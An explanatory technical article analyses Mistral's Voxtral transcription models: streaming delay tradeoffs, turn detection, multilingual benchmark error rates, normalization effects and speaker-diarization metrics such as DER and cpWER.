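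The researchers compared Ada RMS-Norm with two simpler methods. One adds a vector for the delay to the decoder's input, as in the original version of delayed streams modeling. The other puts a special token for the delay into the text and has to repeat it whenever the old one leaves the decoder's attention window. These two methods performed about equally well on three languages, but Ada RMS-Norm learned faster and made fewer errors than either.

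Version 3 also uses Ada RMS-Norm. Customers can set the delay for each session to anything from 80 to 1,200 milliseconds, or to exactly 2,400. The February model had the same options, but according to vLLM, anyone running it on their own servers had to change the delay in a configuration file.

### Problems in training

Adding audio and text vectors together caused a problem that the batch models don't have. During training, the text vectors grew and the audio vectors shrank, so the sum contained less and less information about the sound. The model increasingly relied on the text it had already written instead of the audio. In the extreme case, such a model would predict the next words from that text alone.

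The researchers found that this happened because the decoder's scores for possible tokens kept growing. The decoder uses the same numbers to score tokens and to represent them in its input, so larger scores meant larger text vectors. After Mistral added a penalty on large scores, both kinds of vector stabilized in size.

The new encoder started from random numbers, while the decoder started from a trained text model. Training the decoder on the encoder's early, meaningless audio vectors could have damaged what it had already learned. Mistral therefore froze the decoder for the first 5% of training, until the encoder produced useful vectors, and then trained the whole model together.

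The researchers noticed a third problem only when they used the finished model, which did worse when a stream started directly with speech. Adding 32 frames of silence (about 2.6 seconds) at the start reduced the error rate on long English recordings from 10.98% to 7.73%, and on FLEURS from 9.06% to 8.72%. The silence doesn't delay the transcript, because the software can process it all at once before the audio arrives. The researchers suspect that the model uses these first positions as "attention sinks", places for an attention layer to put its weight when nothing else is relevant, but they did not test this.

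### What a longer delay buys

*Voxtral Realtime* reports the February model's error rates at four delays, alongside those of competing batch and live systems. The FLEURS column averages all 13 languages the model supported. The long English recordings include earnings calls and TED talks. Common Voice is Mozilla's collection of short clips from volunteers. The figure for 160 milliseconds comes from vLLM.

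| Model | Delay | FLEURS | Long English recordings | Common Voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voxtral Realtime | 160 ms | 12.60% | – | – |
| Voxtral Realtime | 240 ms | 10.80% | 9.29% | 19.22% |
| Voxtral Realtime | 480 ms | 8.72% | 7.73% | 15.24% |
| Voxtral Realtime | 960 ms | 7.70% | 7.13% | 11.99% |
| Voxtral Realtime | 2,400 ms | 6.73% | 6.93% | 10.47% |
| Scribe v2 Realtime (ElevenLabs) | not stated | 8.34% | 7.43% | 20.85% |
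| GPT-4o mini Transcribe (OpenAI) | not stated | 7.95% | 7.97% | 12.85% |
| Whisper | batch | 8.23% | 7.97% | 14.25% |
| Voxtral Mini Transcribe V2 | batch | 5.90% | 7.11% | 8.07% |

The first few hundred milliseconds of delay improve accuracy the most. Increasing the delay from 240 to 480 milliseconds lowers the error rate on FLEURS by about two percentage points. Increasing it from 960 to 2,400 milliseconds adds six times as much delay but lowers the error rate by only one point.

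The benefit also varies by language. Between the 240 and 2,400 millisecond settings, the English error rate falls from 5.91% to 4.05%, and the Japanese character error rate from 15.17% to 5.50%. Many Japanese words sound alike but are written with different characters, so the model may depend more on the words that follow.

Mistral described Voxtral Realtime as "on par with Whisper" at a delay of 480 milliseconds. Their average error rates across 13 languages are close, at 8.72% for Voxtral Realtime and 8.23% for Whisper, but Whisper made fewer errors in every language except Hindi. In Hindi, the error rates were 12.88% for Voxtral Realtime and 28.87% for Whisper. Without Hindi, the averages are 8.4% for Voxtral Realtime and 6.5% for Whisper. In the eight European languages, Voxtral Realtime made between 13% and 29% more errors than Whisper.

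Hindi also accounts for the model's lead over Whisper at 960 milliseconds. Without Hindi, Voxtral Realtime averages 7.4%, behind Whisper's 6.5%. The two are about level only when the delay reaches 2,400 milliseconds, though that is a good result for a model that can't use the rest of the recording.

The comparison with Scribe v2 Realtime is harder to interpret. With a 480-millisecond delay, Voxtral Realtime was more accurate in only three languages: Chinese, Japanese and Russian. At 960 milliseconds it had the better average, but Scribe led in eight of the 13 languages. Scribe stayed ahead in English, French, Italian, Korean and Portuguese even when Voxtral's delay was 2,400 milliseconds. On Common Voice, however, Scribe made far more errors than Voxtral Realtime at 480 milliseconds. Mistral left out the rival services' delays because each company defines delay differently, so the table can't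 show which live model was most accurate at the same delay.

On long English recordings, the live model at a 2,400-millisecond delay slightly outperformed Mistral's batch model, with an error rate of 6.93% against 7.11%. On FLEURS, the batch model was 0.8 points better. Unlimited access to later sound therefore seems to add little accuracy in long English speech once the model has a couple of seconds of it. The two models differ in other ways too, so this is only a rough measure of how much the causal encoder reduces accuracy.

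Version 3 has the same range of delays and the same way of setting them, so its accuracy probably also improves most over the first half-second of delay. Its error rates may be quite different, since Mistral has added many languages and changed the encoder. Mistral's December post covers the new model's realtime accuracy and is a better guide to version 3 than the February figures.

### Why silence is a poor sign that a caller has finished

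A voice agent needs to know when to answer as well as what the caller said. Many agents use voice activity detection (VAD) to tell from the sound whether someone is speaking, and they answer after a fixed period of silence, regardless of what the caller has said. *Everything Counts* (2025), a study of conversations with voice agents, gives the example of OpenAI's Realtime API, where developers can set the length of that silence in milliseconds.

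Suppose an agent asks a caller for a reference number. The caller reads out "4420", pauses for 0.7 seconds to find their place in the letter, and continues with "1187". An agent that answers after 0.5 seconds of silence will take "4420" as the whole number. It may find no record, or somebody else's, and it starts talking while the caller is still reading. Le Recul reports that Mistral's agent stops talking when a caller interrupts, but this doesn't reverse anything the agent has already done in another system.

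An agent that waits for 1.5 seconds gets the whole number, but it also makes the caller wait 1.5 seconds after "Yes, please" and every other simple reply. *Turn detection*, a documentation page from Mistral's rival AssemblyAI, describes the same tradeoff: deciding too early that the caller has finished splits a phone number into parts, and deciding too late makes the agent feel unresponsive.

Bayrak, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Voice Agent Speak?*, measured this trade-off in six Turkish video calls. They compared 578 turn endings with 633 pauses after which the same speaker continued. The median pause lasted 0.50 seconds and 297 were longer, so an agent that replied after half a second of silence would have interrupted the speaker in almost half of them. To interrupt in no more than 10%, it would have needed to wait 1.38 seconds at the end of every turn. In a call where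 the caller speaks 20 times, that adds up to almost 28 seconds of silence.

### How version 3 detects the end of a turn

The February model had no built-in turn detection. According to the documentation for Vision Agents, a toolkit for building such systems, developers had to pair it with a separate turn-detection program.

Version 3 has built-in turn detection. Mistral added a standalone "head", a small extra output attached to the main network, which predicts what the company calls semantic voice activity. Ordinary VAD would treat the 0.7-second pause in the reference number as the end of speech, but semantic VAD should recognize that the caller hasn't finished. The system then uses the head's predictions to determine whether the turn has ended. According to Le Recul, the system combines acoustic cues with the meaning of the sentence.

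Bayrak and colleagues simulated a simple way to turn such predictions into decisions. After a short silence, the agent checks a model's estimate of how likely it is that the turn is over. If the estimate is above a threshold, the agent answers at once. Otherwise it keeps waiting, up to a longer limit. With a good model, the agent would respond to "Yes, please" almost immediately and wait through the gap after "4420". LiveKit's documentation for a similar tool, its *turn detector*, describes a default wait of between 0.5 and 3 seconds, which gets shorter when a model predicts the end of the turn. Mistral built its voice agent kit on LiveKit's software.

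The words alone often don't show whether the caller has finished. "4420" could be half of a reference number or a complete PIN. Intonation can help, since speakers often keep their pitch up in the middle of a number and lower it at the end. The agent's question would help too, and LiveKit's full model takes the agent's last message as input for this reason. A head that receives only the caller's audio would lack that context.

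In the Turkish study, text helped only a little. Bayrak and colleagues trained a language model to estimate from a transcript whether a turn had ended. Given one real ending and one pause, it rated the real ending as the more likely end of a turn 64% of the time, against 50% for guessing. An earlier LiveKit detector, which also read only text, scored 54%. Adding the trained model's estimate to the silence rule shortened the 1.38-second wait by about 0.1 seconds. The main difficulty was that people often pause after a complete clause and then carry on, which makes the turn look finished in the transcript.

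Simple timing information, such as how long the person had been speaking, was about as informative as the words, and the two together worked better than either alone. This supports Mistral's decision to use both sound and meaning. The study didn't test intonation, which a model with direct access to the audio can use, so Mistral's detector may do considerably better than these results suggest. But the study covered only six conversations in one language, and people may pause differently when they talk to a machine.

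Performance may also vary between languages, because they mark the end of a sentence differently. In Turkish, the verb usually comes last, and its suffixes provide much of the evidence that the sentence is over. Thai speakers often end a sentence with a particle. *Thai Semantic End-of-Turn Detection for Real-Time Voice Agents* (Popit, Rungseesiripak and colleagues, 2025) uses this clue to detect endings from text. A company planning to use Mistral's agent in several languages should test the turn detection in each of them. Mistral includes end-of-turn results in its December post.

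Even perfect turn detection would not let an agent answer immediately, because the agent also needs the caller's last words. In the "referral" example, the full text arrived 660 milliseconds after the caller stopped. Le Recul quotes Mistral's promise that the agent completes each exchange in under a second. Meeting that target would leave about a third of a second for the language model to generate a reply and the text-to-speech model to start speaking. A delay of 240 milliseconds would save another quarter of a second, but in the February model it raised the English error rate on FLEURS from 4.90% to 5.91%. Software could also reduce the wait by feeding the model artificial silence as soon as it detects the end of the turn. The model counts the delay in frames, so it can process six silent frames as fast as the hardware allows.

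## How accurate is it across languages?

On recordings of people reading sentences aloud, Voxtral Small Transcribe 3 gets about one word in 25 wrong, averaged over 45 languages. In Mistral's comparison of seven systems, it ties for first place with a model from Microsoft, and Voxtral Mini Transcribe 3 comes third. The best systems have such similar average error rates that changing the languages tested, or the rules for comparing spellings, can shift an average by more than the gap between them.

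### Mistral's test

Mistral used FLEURS, a public set of recordings in 102 languages. To make it, Conneau, Ma and colleagues (*FLEURS*, 2022) took 2,009 sentences from English Wikipedia that translators had already put into the other languages, and asked three native speakers of each language to record every sentence. Other workers threw out recordings that did not match the text. The researchers reserved 350 sentences for testing. The test recordings average about 16,000 words and 2.8 hours per language, which fits Mistral's description of roughly three hours for each of its 53 languages.

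Every language has translations of the same sentences, so none has easier subject matter. If a model does worse in Telugu than in Italian, it has more trouble with Telugu speech or spelling, or with the particular Telugu speakers recorded.

The comparison covers the 45 languages that all seven systems support. Mistral calculated an error rate for each language and then took the macro-average, which is the plain mean of the 45 rates:

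average = (rate for language 1 + rate for language 2 + … + rate for language 45) / 45

Icelandic therefore counts as much as English. Equal weighting is a reasonable way to judge a multilingual model, but few customers have equal amounts of audio in 45 languages. A company with 80% of its calls in Dutch and 20% in Hindi would learn more from 0.8 × the Dutch rate + 0.2 × the Hindi rate.

Four of the 45 rates, those for Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Thai, are character error rates. Conneau and colleagues note that transcribers of Korean and Japanese use spaces irregularly, which makes word counts unreliable. Character rates are usually lower than word rates, because one wrong character makes a whole word wrong. "One word in 25" is therefore slightly imprecise, though using character rates helps all seven systems in the same way.

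### The seven systems compared

Mistral ran each system twice, once letting it detect the language itself ("inferred") and once telling it the language ("forced").

| System | Language detected | Language forced | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voxtral Small Transcribe 3 | 4.1% | 4.0% | 0.1 |
| Microsoft AI Transcribe 2 | 4.1% | 4.0% | 0.1 |
| Voxtral Mini Transcribe 3 | 4.6% | 4.5% | 0.1 |
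| Gemini 3.5 Transcribe (Google) | 6.1% | 4.5% | 1.6 |
| Scribe v2 (ElevenLabs) | 4.9% | 4.9% | 0.0 |
| GPT Transcribe (OpenAI) | 6.3% | 5.6% | 0.7 |
| Whisper large-v3 (OpenAI) | 16.0% | 14.9% | 1.1 |

The table treats the second figure for each system in Mistral's October chart as the "Forced" one, although the chart's legend lists "Forced" first. If the first figures were the forced ones, six of the seven systems would do worse when told the correct language, and Scribe would do the same. Gemini's error rate would rise by a third, which is very unlikely. The order of the systems also supports the table's reading, since the second figures rise steadily from 4.0% to 14.9% and the first figures do not.

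Small and Microsoft's model tie for the top scores in the chart. In October, Mistral called Small state of the art and said it outperformed Whisper, Scribe v2 and Gemini, but did not mention Microsoft's model. Le Recul complained that Mistral's full charts contradict several of its claimed first places. Mistral's December post more accurately says that Small "matches" the Microsoft model.

Mini ranks third on its own when the systems detect the language themselves, but it ties with Gemini at 4.5% when Mistral specifies the language. Mini still does well for a model with 4 billion parameters. It makes about 12% more errors than Small, and less than a third as many as Whisper large-v3, which OpenAI released in 2023.

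Mistral's models have probably also improved since February, when Voxtral Mini Transcribe V2 had an average error rate of 5.9% on FLEURS over 13 languages. The new Mini has a lower average over 45 languages, many of which have less training data. But Mistral may have changed its scoring rules since then, so the improvement in any one language could be larger or smaller than the averages suggest.

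### Why it helps to know the language

A system that picks the wrong language can recognize every sound correctly and still write the wrong words. Conneau and colleagues saw this in 2022 with a model that received no information about the language. Urdu and Hindi sound much alike, but Urdu is written in a form of the Arabic script and Hindi in Devanagari. The model transcribed many of the Urdu recordings in Devanagari, so almost nothing matched the correct transcript.

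The system loses less accuracy when it confuses closely related languages that share a script. Suppose a Norwegian says "Jeg vet ikke hva det heter" (I don't know what it's called), and the system takes it for Danish and writes "Jeg ved ikke hvad det hedder". Three of the six words are wrong, an error rate of 50%. The 45 languages include several such pairs, among them Czech and Slovak, Malay and Indonesian, and Bulgarian and Macedonian.

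A rough calculation shows how often this would have to happen. If a wrong guess makes every word in a sentence wrong, and p is the share of speech in which the system guesses wrong, then

detected rate = (1 − p) × forced rate + p × 100%

For Gemini, 6.1% and 4.5% give a p of 1.7%, or about one sentence in 60. The figure is about one in 135 for GPT Transcribe and around one in 1,000 for Voxtral Small, although rounding makes the Voxtral figure very uncertain. If many of the wrong guesses are between closely related languages, as in the Norwegian example, the true shares are higher.

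The mistakes may also be concentrated in a few languages. Gemini's gap of 1.6 points adds up to 72 points over 45 languages, so a single language that it nearly always mistook for another could account for the whole gap. In that case, a customer working in French or Polish would gain nothing from forcing the language. South Asian languages may be among the hardest to identify. The better of the two baseline language-identification models that Conneau and colleagues trained in 2022 was right 73% of the time overall, but only 52% of the time for those languages.

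Gemini's gap may also come partly from having more languages to choose from. According to Google's *Intelligent transcription with Gemini 3.5 Transcribe*, it detects over 85 languages, compared with 53 for Voxtral. But the number of languages can't be the main factor, because Microsoft's model supports 60 and has almost no gap. Mistral's training probably helps, since Voxtral learns to produce a language code before it writes any words.

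On FLEURS, forcing the language lowers Voxtral's average error rate by only a tenth of a point, so it hardly matters for clear, complete sentences. It probably matters more for short replies, which contain few clues about the language. The French "oui" sounds like the English "we", so a clip containing only that sound could be either. A French clinic that records one-word answers therefore has good reason to force French.

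Forcing the language is less suitable when speakers switch languages. Voxtral's input format has one language code, placed before the transcript, so a customer can't use it to mark which parts of a meeting are in German and which are in English.

### When two spellings of the same words count as errors

A scoring program compares text, so by default it counts "ten" and "10" as different words. Testers therefore run both transcripts through a normalizer, a program that converts different ways of writing the same thing into one form.

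Suppose a French speaker says that a ticket costs 97 euros. The correct transcript is "Le billet coûte 97 euros", and the model writes "Le billet coute quatre-vingt-dix-sept euros". The model has heard everything correctly. French has accepted "coute" without the accent since a spelling reform in 1990, and "quatre-vingt-dix-sept" is 97 in words. The word error rate depends entirely on the normalizer:

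| Normalization | Errors | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | "coute" for "coûte"; "quatre-vingt-dix-sept" for "97" | 2 / 5 = 40% |
| Lower-case letters, and spaces in place of punctuation | "coute" for "coûte"; "quatre" for "97"; "vingt", "dix" and "sept" inserted | 5 / 5 = 100% |
| The same, after turning number words into digits | "coute" for "coûte" | 1 / 5 = 20% |
| The same, with both spellings of "coûte" treated as equal | None | 0% |

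In the second row, simple normalization makes the score worse because replacing the hyphens with spaces turns one wrong word into four. If the model had written "97 €" and the program deleted the euro sign as a symbol, the word "euros" would count as missing.

A normalizer needs separate number rules for each language. Ghazaryan (2026), in *Speech-to-text normalization for French, German, and Spanish*, explains why for three of them. French builds some numbers from twenties, so 97 is "four-twenty-ten-seven". German puts the units before the tens, and Spanish number words can change with the gender of the noun. Ghazaryan writes for Gladia, which sells transcription, but anyone can check these points in a grammar book. A normalizer for 53 languages must handle many more such cases.

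Accents are hard to score because some are optional and others change the meaning. The normalizer that OpenAI published with Whisper has a setting that removes them, so that "café" becomes "cafe" in the example from Mintlify's guide. With that setting, "coute" would no longer count as an error, but "pêche" (fishing) and "péché" (sin) would become identical, so a model could confuse the two without being penalized. A computer may also store "é" as either one character or an "e" followed by a separate accent, even though the two look the same. Conneau and colleagues supply a version of the FLEURS text that removes this difference in storage, along with capitals and punctuation.

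Whisper's normalizer also causes problems in languages that write vowels as marks attached to consonants. A blog post by thennal10, *Whisper's evaluated metrics are kind of wrong for a bunch of languages*, shows that the normalizer replaces these marks with spaces. In Hindi, दिन (day) and दीन (poor) differ only in the vowel mark. The normalizer turns both into "द न", so a model that confuses them is not marked wrong.

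Mistral released its multilingual normalizer as open source, which makes its results much easier to check. FLEURS is also public, so anyone who pays for the transcription can repeat the comparison and see how much each rule affects the ranking. This is worth checking because a company that writes a normalizer sees its own model's output every day and may cover that model's formatting more thoroughly than its rivals'. For example, Google says Gemini 3.5 Transcribe formats text automatically. If Gemini writes "15 km" where the correct transcript has "15 kilometres", its score depends on whether Mistral included a rule for that abbreviation.

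### Why other companies publish different averages

Microsoft, Google and Mistral all report averages on FLEURS, but they rarely agree on the figure for a given model.

| System | Tester | Languages | Average error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft AI Transcribe 2 | Microsoft | "Top 25" | 3.4% |
| Microsoft AI Transcribe 2 | Mistral | 45 | 4.1% detected, 4.0% forced |
| Microsoft AI Transcribe 2 | Microsoft | 60 | 5.2% |
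| Scribe v2 | Mistral | 45 | 4.9% |
| Scribe v2 | Microsoft | 43 | 5.53% |
| Gemini 3.5 Transcribe | Google | "Top languages and locales" | 5.04% |
| Gemini 3.5 Transcribe | Mistral | 45 | 6.1% detected, 4.5% forced |

The three figures for Microsoft's model, MAI-Transcribe-2, show how much the result depends on the choice of languages. Microsoft AI's product page, *MAI Transcribe 2*, gives the lowest figure, and its launch announcement, *MAI-Transcribe-2 is the fastest, most accurate and cheapest speech recognition model* (2026), gives the highest. If these two figures are comparable, the 35 languages outside the top 25 average about 6.5%, nearly double the rate for the top 25.

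That announcement also claims first place on FLEURS. Microsoft published it on 3 September, almost seven weeks before Voxtral 3 came out, so the claim does not contradict Mistral's tie.

In June, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Transcribe-1.5 Model Card* (2026) listed an error rate of 5.53% for Scribe v2, while Mistral measured 4.9%. The two tests share 39 languages, but Microsoft's also includes Assamese, Odia, Punjabi and Tamil, and Mistral's also includes Filipino, Icelandic, Latvian, Macedonian, Malay and Persian. Microsoft's languages may be harder, the companies may have normalized the text differently, or ElevenLabs may have updated the model. The 0.6-point difference is larger than the gap between Voxtral Small and Voxtral Mini, so comparing figures from different companies' charts is close to meaningless. Mistral's chart is useful mainly because one tester scored all seven systems in the same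 way.

### Weak languages inside the average

An average of 4.0% across 45 languages could mean 4% in every language, or 3% in 40 languages and 12% in the other five. The difference would matter a great deal to customers working in those five. Mistral's chart does not show which is closer to the truth.

Earlier models had a very wide spread. In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), OpenAI reported FLEURS results for its first Whisper models. The best of them had these error rates in some of the languages on Mistral's list:

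| Language | Word error rate, best 2022 Whisper model |
|---|---|
| Catalan | 7.3% |
| Czech | 13.3% |
| Danish | 13.8% |
| Bulgarian | 14.6% |
| Bengali | 104.1% |

A result like the one for Bengali would add 2.3 points to an average error rate over 45 languages, which is more than half of Voxtral Small's average. Poor results in some languages probably still raise Whisper large-v3's average too. In Mistral's February tests, Whisper averaged 8.2% over 13 of these languages, all widely spoken. If that still holds, the other 32 must average about 18% for the overall average to reach 14.9%. Voxtral's lead over Whisper is therefore likely to be much smaller in German or Spanish than in the languages Whisper transcribes poorly.

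Voxtral's low average error rate limits how bad its weak languages can be. The rates for its 45 languages add up to 180 percentage points, so at most nine languages could have a rate of 20%, and only if the other 36 had no errors. A few could still have rates of 10% or 15%. The 2025 Voxtral Mini Transcribe had a weakness of this kind in Arabic, and February's live model had one in Hindi.

### Languages outside the average

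Eight of Voxtral's 53 languages are missing from the comparison because at least one rival does not support them. Companies tend to add languages with plenty of recorded speech first, so these eight are probably harder to transcribe than average. If Small had an error rate of 10% in them, its average would rise from 4.0% over the 45 compared languages to 4.9% over all 53. If the rate were 20%, the average would be 6.4%.

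One of the eight is probably Croatian, Irish or Maltese, the three official EU languages missing from the list of 45. None of them is among the 60 languages in Microsoft AI's *MAI-Transcribe-2 Model Card* (2026), so Mistral had to leave out whichever one Voxtral supports. Croatian seems most likely because it has far more speakers than the other two.

Independent results are scarce for most less common languages. In October 2025, the multilingual section of the *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025), a public comparison with open code, covered only German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese. A company that needs Gujarati or Estonian will have to test the model on its own recordings.

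### Reading aloud is easier than conversation

People who read a Wikipedia sentence aloud know how it ends before they start. The text is grammatical, and they rarely restart, trail off or talk over someone else. Phone calls contain restarts, unfinished sentences, overlapping speech and ungrammatical phrasing, often on a poor line.

Mistral's February results for its live model give some idea of the difference. With a delay of 480 milliseconds, the model made over 50% more errors on long English recordings than on the English part of FLEURS. Most of the speakers in the long recordings had prepared what they were going to say, so the model would probably make even more errors on casual conversation.

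FLEURS recordings also last no more than 30 seconds. The 2025 Voxtral models processed audio in 30-second chunks, so each recording would fit in a single chunk. If version 3 works the same way, its 4% result doesn't measure how well it transcribes words split between chunks, or whether it keeps track of its position in an hour-long file.

The range of speakers is narrow too. At most three people recorded each sentence, all of them native speakers, and Conneau and colleagues describe the English as American and the Spanish as Latin American. The scores may overstate the model's accuracy for a Spanish company with customers in Seville, or for a meeting held in English between Finns and Koreans. Each FLEURS sentence is also in a single language, whereas many bilingual people switch languages mid-sentence.

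Small differences on a test like this may not predict which model works best in practice. Alibaba's Qwen team added internal tests for this reason, noting in its *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026) that speech recognition models might differ little on public benchmarks. A customer choosing between Voxtral Small and Microsoft's model, which tied at 4.0%, would learn more by testing both on an hour of their own recordings with a carefully checked transcript.

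## How well does it tell speakers apart?

In Mistral's tests on meetings and phone calls, Voxtral Small Transcribe 3 had an error rate of 18.4%, counting both wrong words and words given to the wrong speaker. That was the lowest rate of the seven systems tested, but only 0.6 points below that of the best rival, from the diarization company pyannoteAI. Voxtral Mini Transcribe 3 did almost as well as Small.

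### The usual pipeline

Most diarization systems work out who is speaking separately from what they say. Watanabe, Mandel and colleagues (2020), in *CHiME-6 Challenge*, describe a typical pipeline, which they built as a starting point for entrants in a research competition:

1. A speech detector marks where anyone is talking. It never marks a stretch shorter than 0.3 seconds.
2. A neural network turns each piece of speech into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the voice. Two pieces from the same person should get similar numbers.
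3. A clustering program groups the pieces by voice. It starts with each piece in its own group and keeps merging the two most similar groups. The researchers knew that every recording had four speakers, so they had the program stop at four groups.
4. A speech recognition model transcribes each piece, which already has a speaker label from its group.

If a piece of audio contains two voices, its embedding mixes them, so newer systems add a step after speech detection. In this step, a segmentation model finds where the speaker changes and where two people talk at once, as Hervé Bredin, who created the pyannote software, explained in a 2026 talk for the conference organiser AI Engineer.

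Many commercial services transcribe the whole recording first, then match the words to speakers by time. If the transcript places the word "yes" between 12.4 and 12.6 seconds and the diarization program places a change of speaker at 12.5, the software has to guess who said it. If the speakers overlap, the word may fit both. pyannoteAI's *Feature overview* lists an "exclusive" mode that makes matching easier by allowing only one speaker at a time.

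### How Voxtral labels speakers

Voxtral's decoder writes the speaker labels and times in the same sequence as the words, so there is no separate matching step. This means the decoder can use the words to help identify the speaker, while a program that groups embeddings can use only the sound. For example, if someone asks "Marta, did you get the contract?" and the next words are "Yes, this morning", a new person has probably started talking, even if the two voices sound alike.

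Keeping speaker labels consistent is difficult for Voxtral. A clustering program compares pieces from the entire recording before it assigns any labels. Voxtral's decoder can also draw on the whole recording, but it can't change a label after assigning it. If version 3 still encodes audio in separate 30-second chunks, the decoder alone has to match a voice in minute 25 to the same voice in minute 2.

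pyannoteAI lets customers state how many speakers to expect, which helps to prevent one person from ending up with two labels. Mistral's published input format has no place for this number.

Mistral's overview of Voxtral Mini Transcribe 3 lists only segment times, so customers who need the time of each word may want to check whether the model provides it. Version 2 could give start and end times for either segments or single words, according to Mistral's documentation, *Offline Transcription*.

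### Two ways to count errors

The older measure, diarization error rate (DER), compares two timelines of who spoke when. One comes from the system and the other from human annotators. The tester adds up three kinds of wrong time and divides by the total speaking time in the human timeline:

DER = (missed speech + false alarms + speaker confusion) / total speaking time

Missed speech is time when someone was talking but the system marked no speaker. False alarms are the reverse, and confusion is time the system assigned to the wrong person. The calculation ignores the words spoken, and it counts one second of two people talking at once as two seconds of total speaking time.

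The newer measure, the concatenated minimum-permutation word error rate (cpWER), comes from the 2020 CHiME-6 challenge. The challenge used recordings of 20 real dinner parties, each with four friends and lasting at least two hours. In one track, entrants received only the raw recordings and had to work out who said what. According to *A Review of Speaker Diarization* (2021), cpWER was the main measure for that track and DER was a secondary one.

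To calculate it, the tester joins everything each person said into one long text, and does the same for each label in the system's transcript. The labels are arbitrary, so the tester tries every way of matching them to the real people and keeps the one with the fewest errors:

cpWER = min over π of [ Σₖ (Sₖ + Dₖ + Iₖ) / Σₖ Nₖ ]

Here π is one way of matching labels to people. Sₖ, Dₖ and Iₖ are the numbers of substitutions, deletions and insertions for person k under that matching, and Nₖ is the number of words that person spoke. With four people, there are 24 possible matchings.

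Suppose Anna and Ben have this 20-word conversation, and the system gets every word right but gives one of Ben's replies to Anna:

| Speaker | Words | System's label |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | Can we move the launch to Friday? | Speaker 1 |
| Ben | Yes, that works. | Speaker 1 (wrong) |
| Anna | Great, I will tell the printers. | Speaker 1 |
| Ben | Ask them for proofs. | Speaker 2 |

The ordinary word error rate ignores the speaker labels, so it is 0 / 20, or 0%. For cpWER, the tester matches Speaker 1 to Anna and Speaker 2 to Ben. Anna's text has three extra words and Ben's lacks three, so the rate is (3 + 3) / 20, or 30%. The opposite matching would give 130%, so the tester discards it.

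Only 15% of the words have the wrong label, but each of those words counts as two errors, an insertion for one person and a deletion for the other. DER counts the mistake once and measures it by duration. If the conversation contains 8 seconds of speech and "Yes, that works" takes 0.8 of them, the DER is 10%.

### The case for counting words

In its December post, Mistral argued that timing-based measures have shortcomings and that testers should use transcription-based ones. *DER vs. cpWER* (Oexle, Kondrat and Yoshioka, 2026), a paper from Mistral's competitor AssemblyAI, had made a detailed case for the same view in July. It shows that DER, a timing-based measure, can change enormously when the transcript doesn't change at all.

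Oexle and colleagues took 30 seconds of a real meeting and wrote a perfect transcript, with all 111 words under the right speaker. When they split it at every pause longer than a quarter of a second, its DER was 0.3%. When they joined sentences across pauses of up to three seconds, as a meeting app might to make readable paragraphs, the DER rose to 51.5%. Nearly all of that was false alarms during the pauses, which the human annotators had marked as silence. The cpWER was 0% both times.

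They built that example by hand, but the effect also appears in real output. They scored their company's transcript of a full meeting using different limits on the pauses they bridged when joining words into stretches of speech. DER was 47.8% with a limit of 0.25 seconds, 14.5% with a limit of three seconds and 19.0% with no limit. Speaker confusion accounted for only about one percentage point each time.

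Watanabe and colleagues had run into the same problem with the CHiME-6 recordings. Some of the utterances the annotators marked included long pauses, so the researchers made a second, more precise timeline by aligning the transcripts with the audio. Their system's DER on the final test recordings was 62.0% against the first timeline and 68.2% against the second.

DER can also be too lenient. Oexle and colleagues wrote a flawed transcript of a dinner-party clip, in which short replies such as "a bear" and "yeah" were assigned to the wrong people and one of the four guests disappeared. The DER was only 15.1% because the misassigned replies were short, but the cpWER was 30.7%. Those replies would matter to anyone using the transcript to find out who agreed to what.

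*Once more Diarization* (2024) gives another reason to prefer cpWER. If two people talk at the same time and the system swaps their words, the timeline still correctly shows both of them speaking, so DER counts no error, while cpWER counts the swapped words as mistakes.

### The case for keeping timing

cpWER doesn't measure whether the times in a transcript are right. If every start time were ten seconds late, the score would be the same, but clicking on a sentence would play the wrong part of the recording. Timing errors are a particular concern with Voxtral because it generates times the same way it generates words.

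Some uses depend more on timing than on the words. pyannoteAI's *Overlapping Speech and Speaker Separation* gives the example of film dubbing, where the new voice has to start and stop with the original. Call centres also measure how long the agent talks and how often one side interrupts the other.

cpWER also mixes two kinds of error. Where most mislabelled words count twice, it is roughly

cpWER ≈ word error rate + 2 × share of words given to the wrong speaker

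A system that gets 8% of words wrong and assigns 5% to the wrong speaker would score 18%, the same as one that gets 16% wrong and assigns 1% to the wrong speaker. A lawyer checking who made a promise would probably prefer the system with fewer speaker errors, while someone searching a recording for a product name would prefer the one with fewer word errors. DER counts missed speech separately from speech assigned to the wrong speaker, so Oexle and colleagues could tell that the speaker labels in their full meeting were mostly right.

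Testers can partly fix the problems with DER by publishing their rules for pauses and applying them to every system. They can also count errors in the hardest moments, which are overlapping speech and the moments around a change of speaker. Some testers leave these out, but pyannoteAI says it counts both when it scores its open-source model.

For meeting notes and interviews, cpWER is the better single measure because it counts the mistakes that readers notice. It is also cheaper because it requires only a correct transcript with speaker names. Oexle and colleagues estimate that preparing one costs about a tenth as much as preparing a precise timeline.

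Mistral and AssemblyAI both sell transcripts, so they benefit if customers judge systems by word-based measures. pyannoteAI mainly sells the timeline of who spoke when, yet its system came close to the top in Mistral's word-based comparison.

### Mistral's October results

Mistral published these cpWER figures at launch:

| System | Average cpWER |
|---|---|
| Voxtral Small Transcribe 3 | 18.4% |
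| Voxtral Mini Transcribe 3 | 18.6% |
| Pyannote Orchestrator (Precision 3) | 19.0% |
| Microsoft AI Transcribe 2 | 20.3% |
| Scribe v2 (ElevenLabs) | 23.0% |
| Voxtral Mini Transcribe 2 | 30.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Transcribe (Google) | 38.4% |

Each figure is the plain average of the rates on five public test sets:

| Test set | Recordings | Language |
|---|---|---|
| AMI-IHM | Meetings, through headset microphones | English |
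| AMI-SDM | The same meetings, through one distant microphone | English |
| Switchboard | Phone calls between strangers | English |
| Switchboard CallHome | Phone calls between relatives and friends | Probably English |
| AISHELL-4 | Meetings, through microphones on the table | Mandarin |

The clearest result is that the new Mini makes about 40% fewer errors than its version 2 predecessor, which would have come second to last in this comparison.

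Small's lead over pyannoteAI is much less certain. It averages 0.6 points across five test sets, so a three-point lead on one set and ties on the other four would be enough to produce it. The October chart doesn't show the results for each set. The AMI meetings also count twice, once for each type of microphone, so they make up 40% of the average.

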